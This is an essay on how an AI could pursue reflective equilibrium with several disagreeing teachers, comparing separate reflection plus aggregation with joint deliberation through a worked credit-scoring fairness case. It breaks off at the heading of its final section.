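# Reflective equilibrium with many disagreeing teachers: reflect separately and combine, or deliberate together

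## One AI, several teachers: the problem and a worked case

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together, after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term also refers to the method of reaching that state, which is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It also looks like a natural way for an AI to learn values from people. The AI can ask someone to judge cases, propose principles that would explain those judgements, point out where the two conflict, and ask which to revise.

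That plan is clear enough when the AI has a single teacher, meaning a person whose judgements and principles it is meant to learn from. When several teachers disagree, the AI has at least two options. It can take each teacher through the method separately and then combine the views they reach, or it can run one process of reflection for the whole group.

### Principles and judgements

The method began in logic, before it had a name. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he answered that we test a rule against the particular inferences we accept, and correct particular inferences against rules we refuse to give up. Suppose a roulette player sees red come up six times and concludes that black is due. Once he sees that this conflicts with the rule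 he applies to every other run of independent events, he will usually drop the inference and keep the rule, though in other cases people give up the rule instead.

John Rawls named the method and made it famous in ethics. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first edition 1971) starts from considered judgements, which are moral judgements that people make carefully when they have the ability, the opportunity and the wish to get the answer right. Rawls excludes judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Someone with a pending loan application, for example, is a poor judge of lending rules.

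He also sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation, which is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. If we discard hesitant judgements at the start, we lose that pull before anyone can look for a principle that would support it. An AI that logged only its teachers' confident answers would lose their hesitant judgements in the same way.

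Some considered judgements are what Rawls calls provisional fixed points, such as the judgements that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. We are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, so we would like principles to guide us there. We look for a principle that accounts for the firm judgements and see what it implies for other cases. If an implication conflicts with a judgement, we revise the principle or the judgement. We can revise even the fixed points. The result is an equilibrium because principles and judgements agree, and it is reflective because the person knows which principles their judgements conform to and where those principles come from. A new case or argument can still upset it.

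Many people begin by thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that age, unlike race, changes for everyone. A rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it applies across whole lifetimes. Some are surprised to conclude that rationing by age might be acceptable under some conditions.

How much a person's views change through reflection depends a good deal on what they consider. In narrow reflective equilibrium, they have considered only principles that roughly match what they already thought, and have resolved the discrepancies. In wide reflective equilibrium, they have also weighed rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as ethics, psychology and economics. Their sense of justice may or may not change radically as a result.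 Rawls thought that only the wide kind mattered to moral philosophy, but he doubted that anyone could fully reach it, since nobody can examine every possible conception of justice. He settled for comparing his own theory with a few traditional rivals.

The difference between narrow and wide equilibrium matters once more than one person is involved. A utilitarian and a Kantian can each be in narrow equilibrium, and the coherence of their views gives no reason to prefer either. Wide equilibrium at least requires each to consider the other's arguments. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide form, added that the background theories should draw on judgements other than the ones the principle was meant to explain. Otherwise a person may count the same conviction twice, as evidence for the principle and as part of the theory behind it.

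### Who supplies what, and who revises

Rawls could say that, for the purposes of his book, only the author's and the reader's views counted, but that restriction isn't justified for an AI that serves many people. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) maps the method onto the training of language models. There, people's rankings of model outputs and feedback from stakeholders serve as considered judgements after filtering for quality and bias, and the model's written constitution supplies principles. This approach puts contradictory moral signals into a single pool, a choice that needs justification.

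Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, takes up the corresponding question of what philosophers should do with public opinion. She sorts existing accounts by who supplies the judgements, who supplies the principles, and who revises them. On the individual account, which she finds in Daniels and T. M. Scanlon among others, one philosopher does all three. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, wanted the public and the philosopher each to supply both judgements and principles. David Miller takes principles from the public and judgements from the philosopher. Baderin prefers the reverse, which she traces to the early Rawls, because she thinks people with no theory to defend are less likely to adjust their judgements about cases to fit one.

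In her table the philosopher does the revising on every account, except that the entry for Wolff and de-Shalit reads "Philosopher (& public?)". The question mark is there because they sometimes describe their interviewees as a source of material and sometimes as partners in the reasoning. For an AI with several teachers those are two different procedures, so her questions give three arrangements to compare:

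| Procedure | Who supplies the judgements | Who supplies the principles | Who does the revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person | Each teacher, for their own equilibrium | Each teacher, with rival principles put forward by the AI | Each teacher separately; a rule then combines the results |
| Joint, pooled | All the teachers, into one pool | All the teachers, into the same pool | The AI |
| Joint, live discussion | All the teachers | All the teachers | The teachers together, in conversation |

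The rule in the first row is an aggregation rule: it turns several people's lists of accepted propositions into one collective list. It does its work after everyone has stopped reflecting, so nobody's reflection has tested what comes out. In the pooled form the AI treats the whole pile of judgements and principles as if one rather conflicted person had produced it, and looks for the revisions that would make it coherent. (A further option, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus, is to look only for shared political principles that people can each support from their own moral outlook.)

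Baderin has two complaints about Wolff and de-Shalit's version that carry over to any joint procedure. The first is that it is vague about whether to merge everyone's principles first and weigh them against everyone's merged judgements, or to bring public opinion into equilibrium before weighing it against the philosopher's convictions. The second is that it assumes people have principles to contribute, when often they have none, or have ones that clash with their own verdicts. She cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols in which people rejected the abstract principle that anyone can deserve extra rewards for lucky talents, but tended to say of concrete cases that the more talented did deserve more. Real teachers will be at least this messy, but the three in the following case are much tidier, which makes it easier to see what each procedure does with their views.

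### The lending case

Ana, Ben and Chloe are teaching an AI that advises a bank. The bank would like to use a credit-scoring tool to decide who gets a loan. The tool is imperfect, in that some of the people it approves will default. Applicants come from two groups, and a larger share of the first group would repay. The agenda, meaning the propositions on which the AI needs judgements, consists of three propositions and their negations:

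- **p**: among the borrowers whom the tool approves, the same share must repay in both groups.
- **q**: both error rates must be equal across the groups. The tool must turn away the same share of the people who would repay, and approve the same share of the people who would default.
- **u**: the bank may use the imperfect tool.

The first two are general requirements on scoring tools, and u is a verdict about a case. Since u doesn't specify where the bank sets its cut-offs, a person who accepts u thinks there is some setting at which the bank may go ahead.

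People have also disagreed about p and q in practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants with that label, about the same share reoffended in both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when these rates differ, an imperfect tool whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for both.

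Her proof uses four quantities. In the lending case, "positive" means approved, the reverse of the COMPAS debate, where it meant high risk. The prevalence is the share of a group who would repay. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved borrowers who repay, and p requires this to be equal across groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would default whom the tool approves, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would repay whom it turns away. q concerns these two error rates.

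Now count the approved people in one group. As a fraction of the whole group, prevalence × (1 − FNR) get a loan and repay it, while (1 − prevalence) × FPR get a loan and default. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If p holds, PPV is the same in both groups. If the false negative rates are also equal, prevalence is the only term on the right that differs, so the false positive rates must differ and q fails.

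Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would repay. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the tool approves would repay (PPV = 0.8), and the tool turns away 20% of those who would repay (FNR = 0.2). Out of 1,000 applicants in the first group, 600 would repay and the tool approves 480 of them. Those 480 are 80% of the approvals, so the tool also approves 120 of the 400 defaulters, or 30%. Out of 1,000 applicants in the second group, it approves 320 of the 400 repayers and 80 of the 600 defaulters, or 13.3%. The bank could lower the first group's 30% to 13.3% and keep PPV at 0.8, but it would have to turn away about 64% of that group's repayers, compared with 20% in the second. Alternatively, it could let PPV differ between the groups. If the tool turned away 20% of the repayers and approved 20% of the defaulters in each group, 85.7% of approved borrowers would repay in the first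 group and 72.7% in the second.

The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate, if the tool never approves anybody who would default, or if the bank approves no one. By stipulation, none of these is true in the lending case.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that output a probability. Their first condition, calibration, is that a score mean the same thing in each group, so that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in either group. Calibration is closely related to p, but a calibrated score can still violate p at a particular cut-off. The second condition is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same hold for people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction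 is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates (prevalence, in the formula). Even a tool that only nearly meets all three must be close to one of these exceptions.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a longer list of fairness requirements would not settle the matter. Whenever the two groups' data differ, a tool that passes every test on a finite checklist will still fail some test that is not on it. They also point out that researchers on educational and employment testing had already run into incompatible definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s.

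A more interesting way around the impossibility is to change the repayment rates themselves. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, note that the impossibility results treat people's behaviour as fixed, when people respond to what is at stake. If an institution adjusts the rewards and penalties until both groups behave alike, p and q can both hold. But the same decision may then carry different consequences for members of different groups. For example, a bank might have to charge one group more for missing a payment. Many people would call that unfair too, so the lending case leaves it out by keeping behaviour fixed.

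### How each teacher got there

At the start Ana, Ben and Chloe each found all three propositions attractive. Each then had to drop one.

Ana used to advise people in debt. She feels surest that approval should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If approved applicants from the second group defaulted more often, loan officers would notice and start to discount those approvals. Kleinberg and colleagues want calibration for the same reason, since without it a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Ana is just as sure that people who would behave alike should face the same odds. So she keeps p and q and concludes that the bank may not use the tool. The AI then objected, again drawing on Kleinberg and colleagues, that the trade-off applies equally to human decision-makers. Ana answers that p and q are requirements on a mechanical rule that processes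 thousands of files, whereas an officer has to hear the applicant out and give reasons. That distinction may not be enough to justify holding them to different requirements, but it keeps her view consistent.

Ben ran a small credit cooperative and remembers how bad the officers' hunches were, so he treated u as nearly fixed. He held q less firmly, and gave it up because of an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. Everyone holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads when that chance is above one half. To add numbers, suppose half the people in one room have coins with a 90% chance of heads and half have coins with a 10% chance, while in a second room the chances are 60% and 40%. About half the people in each room will get heads. Of those people, the predictor misses 10% in the first room and 40% in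 the second. But it used the best possible information about every coin, so it is hard to see how anyone was treated unfairly.

The example also counts against p, which Ben wants to keep. Of the people predicted to get heads, 90% do in the first room and only 60% in the second, so p and q both fail and only calibration holds. Ben replies that his officers would see only "approved" or "declined", and that, as Chouldechova observes, a calibrated score with only two values automatically satisfies p. He ends up accepting p and u but not q.

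Chloe started from two applicants who would both default. Under p, the applicant from the first group has a 30% chance of a loan and the one from the second has a 13.3% chance, which she could not accept. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave her a reason to think p was the wrong requirement. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what we do to people. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* adds that in hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Chloe therefore keeps q and u and rejects p, knowing that more than a quarter of the approved borrowers in the second group will default, compared with one in seven in the first.

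Her view rests on moral assumptions that are often hard to see in the statistics. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) spells out such assumptions for a simpler lending rule, which requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. Anyone who adopts that rule assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower, that only people who repay have a claim that counts, and that equal rates are fair even if they leave both groups worse off. Chloe wants both error rates equal because she rejects the second assumption, but she still seems committed to the other two.

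Perhaps further argument would move one of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the right criterion depends on the use: equal false positive rates when a court is deciding whom to detain, for instance, and calibration when a doctor reads a clinical score and sets a single threshold. The teachers could still disagree about which of these a loan resembles. For now, each teacher has a consistent judgement set (the propositions they accept out of those under discussion) and has faced the main argument against it.

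But the bank needs one answer. The AI can't just adopt whatever most of its teachers accept, because each proposition is accepted by two of the three teachers, and the three propositions are inconsistent. Even Ben and Chloe's agreement on u is less helpful than it looks, because they have different cut-offs in mind. Should the AI treat the three equilibria as finished and look for a better rule to combine them, or reopen the judgements and principles behind them and have the three teachers work on the problem together?

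## First view: let each teacher reflect alone, then combine the results

On the first view, the AI should leave the three equilibria as they are and work on the rule for combining them. Ana, Ben and Chloe have each reached reflective equilibrium, and people who hold this view doubt that a group can do the same.

### Why an equilibrium belongs to someone

Daniels defined wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among beliefs "held by a particular person", as Baderin quotes him. He also tied narrow reflective equilibrium to one person, requiring that the judgements be "acceptable to a given person P at a given time", as Holmgren quotes him in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*. If the AI combined Ana's judgements about applicants with Ben's principles, the resulting beliefs might be consistent, but they would not be anybody's reflective equilibrium.

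This point about the definition bears on why coherence should justify anything. According to the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, people reach the best equilibrium when they are no longer inclined to revise, because their judgements, principles and theories together have the highest credibility for them. A set merged from the three teachers' views could be fully coherent without being credible to any of them.

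Baderin finds the same position in Scanlon, who called the search for equilibrium "essentially a first-person enterprise", and in the philosopher Michael DePaul. DePaul thinks someone who finds a conflict in her views should resolve it by what she is most strongly committed to and what seems to her most likely to be true. On this account, Ben's near certainty about u can't settle the conflict between u and Ana's other commitments, because Ana has to find u credible herself.

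Teachers who reflect alone can still consider one another's judgements. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that people should take others' moral judgements seriously, partly because the comparison can show them how their own social position has shaped what they think. He still leaves the final decision to the individual. Michael Walzer disagrees, because he thinks moral argument is simply an appeal to common meaning. Knight replies that common meanings may rest on factual mistakes, self-interest or brute strength, and that a method that relies on them loses its power to criticise. For instance, people in a town whose banks have always refused to lend to one group may all agree that its members are bad risks.

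Daniels also thought that starting with only the judgements everyone shares, because they look safest, seeks consensus too early. It requires agreement at the start, when agreement is something that reflection might eventually produce. Chloe's case against p began with her judgement about the two defaulters, which Ben did not share. If the AI had kept only the judgements that all three shared, it would have discarded this one before Chloe could work out which principle it counted against.

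How much of a teacher's reflecting the AI could do depends on which of two readings of the method is right. Knight describes both, and credits the distinction to DePaul. On the conservative reading, people revise only to remove incoherence, and the strength of their initial commitments determines which beliefs they give up. Once the AI had a list of Chloe's initial judgements and their strengths, it could compute the rest. DePaul remarked that "perhaps a machine" could do the work. On the radical reading, which he and Knight both prefer, reflection can overturn a judgement however strongly the person held it, and experiences as well as arguments can legitimately change a view. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. His initial commitments may not predict what he will think afterwards. So if the radical reading is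 right, the AI has to keep going back to the teacher, and a simulation of the teacher is a doubtful substitute.

### Independent errors

Separate reflection also has a statistical advantage if moral questions have right answers. Baderin assumes for her purposes that they do, since she treats reflective equilibrium as a tool for finding moral truths rather than as a democratic device.

The relevant result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In it, an odd number of people, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each votes for what they believe and has the same probability r of being right, independently of the others. If r is above one half but below one, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If r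 is above zero but below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any single voter, and larger groups do worse.

With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its chance is

r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

If r is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With eleven such voters, it would be 92%. If r is only 0.4, the majority of three voters is right just 35% of the time. If r is 0.7 but the three talk first, and Ben and Chloe simply defer to Ana, the majority is right only as often as Ana alone, 70% of the time.

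This is the best argument for keeping the teachers apart, but its conditions are hard to meet. People who never meet may still share errors because they grew up with the same newspapers. These teachers also share an AI, and if it presents Hedden's coin example to all three in the same words, it pushes them the same way. It is also not obvious that people are right more than half the time about contested moral questions.

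The theorem also concerns one proposition at a time. Majorities of the teachers accept p, q and u, which can't all be true. Suppose exactly one is false. The teacher who rejects it is right about all three propositions, and the other two are each right about only one. The teachers therefore make five correct judgements out of nine, while the majorities are right about two propositions out of three, which is slightly better than the average teacher. But the collective set is still certain to contain a mistake.

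### What the AI would do

A per-person procedure for the lending case might run as follows.

1. The AI shows a teacher some cases and asks for a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence. It keeps the hesitant verdicts. Knight imagines two theories that each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone faintly accepts all ten of the first theory's verdicts and firmly accepts one of the second's. If the AI discards the faint ones, the second theory wins by one to nil, although the first does better in nine cases out of ten.
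2. It proposes principles that would account for the verdicts, along with rivals that would not. Knight wants people to see the existing theories on an equal footing, and to be free to build a hybrid from the parts they find convincing.
3. It looks for conflicts and shows them to the teacher. Chloe would see the 30% and the 13.3%, and the formula that links them. She would also hear the best arguments for Ana's and Ben's views, without learning whose they were or how many people held them. She decides what to revise.
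4. It repeats this with new cases until the teacher is no longer inclined to change anything. Then it records the judgement set, the principles, the reasons, and what the teacher gave up along the way.
5. When every teacher has finished, it applies an aggregation rule. The bank should have chosen the rule beforehand, so that nobody can pick it for the answer it gives.

Chloe is the only one who rejects p. In a meeting she might drop her objection because Ana is more fluent, or because it is late and two people are waiting for her to agree. In a private session she hears the same arguments without the audience. Once the AI starts combining the results, a majority vote can overrule her as easily as a meeting could, but the AI still has her objection as she would put it, rather than whatever version was left after a group discussion.

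The records also let the bank trace a result to people's reasons. Ana and Ben both accept p, but Ben's defence of it assumes that loan officers never see the full score. If the bank later decides to show it to them, that defence fails, and the AI can infer from the records that p may have lost its majority and that Ben is the person to ask. From a single pool of judgements and principles, it could infer only that p had been popular.

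### Rules for combining the results

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, start from individuals in much the same way. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the will of humanity, which they define as the set of every person's final deliberate judgements about possible futures. They picture this set as a matrix with one row per person. They considered counting only judgements that are coherent or that come out of collective deliberation, but decided against that restriction as a starting point. They acknowledge that getting a single decision from the matrix requires an aggregation rule, and they take no firm position on which one is right.

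The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already suggested one way to do this in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve, and the AI concludes that a more mature Fred would be horrified by the idea. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie, and the AI decides that he doesn't really want to. Goertzel writes that he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him like this.

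His alternative takes people's goals and beliefs as they are. The AI searches for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people hold, and evidence for its beliefs.

We can apply the similarity criterion to the lending case by counting the propositions on which two judgement sets differ. The set that accepts p, q and u differs from each teacher's on only one, but it is inconsistent. Among the consistent sets, Ana's differs from Ben's and Chloe's on two propositions each, for a total of four. Ben's and Chloe's sets also total four, and every other consistent set totals at least five. The search therefore ends in a three-way tie, which the AI would have to break by compactness, by evidence or by giving some teachers more weight. If it minimised the largest difference instead of the total, a fourth set would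 join the tie, the one that rejects all three propositions, a combination none of the teachers believes. Goertzel considers this freedom to choose settings an advantage, and he expects different groups to argue for different settings.

He doesn't require anyone to reflect first, so his proposal covers only the last step. But he suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people display in a reflective frame of mind, to leave out anyone in a rage, and he thinks teaching people to reflect beforehand would be a good idea.

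He also reports experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system in which he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time. Sometimes he ended up very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close by. In the earlier steps, an AI that takes a teacher through one conflict after another could likewise move them needlessly far from their starting views. One precaution would be to show the teacher the nearest consistent sets before they start revising. For someone who begins by accepting p, q and u, those are exactly the views that Ana, Ben and Chloe reached.

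According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel renamed the idea in 2012 because readers confused aggregation with averaging. He wanted a "conceptual blend" of different values, a term he took from research on creativity. This aim is more attractive than averaging but harder to state as a rule.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, looked for rules in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences or judgements into a collective decision. They focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers usually use everybody's comparisons to fit a single model of what people prefer, which merges conflicting preferences without anyone having chosen how.

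Conitzer and colleagues would make the choice explicit. In one of their designs, several people rank the same outputs, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, developers train a model to predict how a particular evaluator would rate an output, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative population. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate answers to factual questions, for reasons close to Condorcet's.

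In their example, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. Under some rules, people can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose three evaluators' honest ratings of an output are 3, 6 and 6. If the rule takes the average, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to their honest rating. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way. A per-person procedure for the bank likewise needs a rule that gives Ana no reason to overstate how sure she is.

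Research on these questions has grown since. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work on when alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of an aggregation rule.

### What developers have built

The best-known early attempt was *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, what rules a chatbot should follow. They used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything unsuitable for training, which left 275 statements.

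Huang and colleagues chose among these using a rule that gives minorities some protection. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement received a score, called its group-aware consensus, equal to the estimated chance that a member of the first group would agree with it multiplied by the same chance for the second group. With groups of 800 and 200 people, a statement accepted by 95% of the large group and 30% of the small group has 82% support overall but scores only 0.285. A statement accepted by 75% of each group scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. The researchers kept the statements that scored above about 0.72.

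They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on a constitution Anthropic had published, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics.

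Participants did very little individual reflection before their votes went into the formula. The researchers' seed statements included one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and one about protecting free speech even for potentially harmful content. Nobody asked participants who agreed with both what the AI should do when the two statements conflict. Ana could have accepted p, q and u on this platform in three clicks.

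Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complained that such statements, for example "The AI should always do the right thing", were often too vague to guide a model. They preferred to interview people one at a time, and recruited 500 participants who were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what they would pay attention to in answering. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life. It continued until it could write a short "values card" that the participant accepted, and it succeeded with 97% of participants.

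In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants voted on whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along chains of arrows, so a vote that A is wiser than B also helps C if others have voted that C is wiser than A. The most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion rose to the top of this ranking as more votes came in, but slipped a little in a simple vote count. The researchers can trace each winning value back to what individuals told the chatbot, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

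This is much closer to the per-person procedure. The interview made people look for the reason behind a first reaction, and the researchers hoped that tying values to past choices would make them harder to plant through speeches or social pressure. But the median participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process, and the chatbot did not systematically test their principles against further cases. The stories also showed participants other people's values before anyone had finished. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have biased the votes, since it wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

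They also object to averaging values. Values depend on context, they argue, and people's values improve as they learn, so averaging produces "the fat middle of wisdom" and loses the most advanced views. Someone who favours separate reflection can accept the point about learning, because it is a reason to let people reflect before combining their views. The point about context doesn't help the bank, because the teachers disagree about the same loans. In about 4% of cases, Klingefjord and colleagues could find no value that both sides considered wiser, and they left the conflict out of the graph, but the bank has to make a decision even when it finds no such value.

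OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a return to larger studies with less conversation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts whose ideal answer might be subjective, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned some of these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI adopted several.

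These participants at least had to give reasons. However, OpenAI concedes that they judged in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles, and that better methods would need to give people more time to deliberate. The researchers also did not take their final proposals back to the participants. In a per-person procedure, this step would let Chloe see the principle the AI had inferred from her verdicts and say if it was wrong.

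In January 2026, the successor to that study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the study's criteria and a way to score answers by them. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which no other participant saw. The criteria people wrote themselves were therefore fairly independent, though Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made ones may have anchored people's responses. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

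The researchers released a full version that keeps the contradictions and a core version that keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary and others wanted it to include the Islamic context, and neither demand appears in the core list. A language model did much of this pruning, with human review, but the participants took no part in it. So although people gave their views separately, the way those views were made coherent was closer to the pooled form of the joint procedure. Hitzig and colleagues note that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample.

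They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the core version did as well as the full one. These results are useful evidence that a short, coherent list can predict what a crowd prefers. The test didn't measure whether members of the crowd would endorse the list after thinking about what it leaves out.

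### Raw opinions or equilibria?

These projects mostly combine raw opinions rather than equilibria, though the moral graph is a partial exception. Their successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about the first view.

The lending case suggests that the missing step matters a lot. If the AI had polled the teachers before they reflected, all of them would have supported p, q and u, and each proposition would have had the maximum group-aware consensus of 1. The bank would have adopted all three and discovered later that they conflict, so it could not act on them together. After reflection, that consensus is gone, and each proposition has only two supporters. If the software put the teachers in a single opinion group, each proposition would score 0.67, just below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used. If it treated each teacher as a separate group, each proposition would score zero.

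Defenders of separate reflection can reply that none of these aggregation rules requires raw opinions. The voting rules that Conitzer and colleagues discuss would work just as well on judgements that people had reached after weeks of thought. The main obstacle is time. Fifteen minutes was enough for one interview about one question, but the procedure for the bank, with its rival principles and repeated conflicts, would probably take each teacher several hours. That is feasible for three people. A model with a worldwide public would require choosing a sample, and Conitzer and colleagues point to research on selecting representative citizens' assemblies.

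The AI would also find it hard to tell whether a teacher has reached an equilibrium or is just tired of the questions. To check, it could return after a week with cases the teacher hasn't seen. If Chloe changed her mind about p at the first new pair of applicants, she hadn't reached an equilibrium. Even a genuine equilibrium may not last, so the AI would need to date each record and check it with the teacher from time to time.

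## Second view: let the teachers reflect together

Under the per-person procedure, Chloe hears the best arguments for Ana's and Ben's views without learning that anybody holds them. This protects her from social pressure, but also hides that two careful people weighed much the same arguments and accepted p. People who favour joint reflection think this fact is itself evidence about p, which would mean that Chloe stopped reflecting too soon.

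### Disagreement as evidence

In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One concludes that each person owes $43, and the other says $45. Most of us think both friends should become much less sure of their answers, even if one of them is right. Philosophers call such friends epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

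Suppose Chloe regards Ana and Ben as her peers about lending. The three views conflict, so at most one is right. Chloe can't assume that the others are mistaken just because they disagree with her, since they could say the same about her. Unless she has an independent reason to trust them less, such as learning that Ben was exhausted during his sessions, she should become less confident. On the strictest version of this argument, she should give each peer's view as much weight as her own, so she can't give her own more than a one in three chance of being right. The same goes for Ana and Ben. Each of the three would then think their own view was probably wrong, so none of them would still be in reflective equilibrium.

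Some philosophers reply that people who have reasoned correctly can keep their views, because the arguments that persuaded them are still good. The teachers also may not be peers, since Ana has spent years with people in debt and Ben has spent years watching loan officers. But their different evidence seems to be another reason for them to talk.

*Re-engineering contested concepts* describes two theorists who begin from the same position, make different but defensible choices, and reach different equilibria. Each has to admit that the other's position is as justified as their own. The paper leaves open whether they should then suspend judgement, keep their views or modify them.

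Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that the answer matters to the method as a whole. A common objection to reflective equilibrium is that competent, rational people could use it and reach widely different, inconsistent views. Tersman thinks advocates of the method can resist this objection by making defensible assumptions about the significance of disagreement. For example, if known disagreement between peers is a reason to keep revising, peers who know their results conflict haven't finished revising, so the method doesn't support both results.

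Defenders of separate reflection can accept all of this. The AI could tell Chloe that two other teachers accept p, give her their reasons, and let her decide what to make of them. Scanlon and Daniels both suggest a similar process, in which people first seek equilibrium alone and then compare results.

Baderin doubts that the process would stay separate for long after the comparison. If we learn that someone disagrees with us, we will want to know why, so we will compare the judgements and principles in both equilibria. By then we are using the other person's as well as our own. Suppose Chloe asks why Ben accepts p and learns that his defence assumes officers see only "approved" or "declined". She asks whether the bank will keep it that way. Ben isn't sure, so he becomes less confident in p, which gives Ana something new to consider. If an AI passes these messages between the three teachers,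 they are already deliberating together, though more slowly than if they were in the same room.

This is a good argument against keeping the teachers ignorant of one another. It doesn't show that they should end up with a single view, because each can still decide what to do with the messages.

### Reflecting in public

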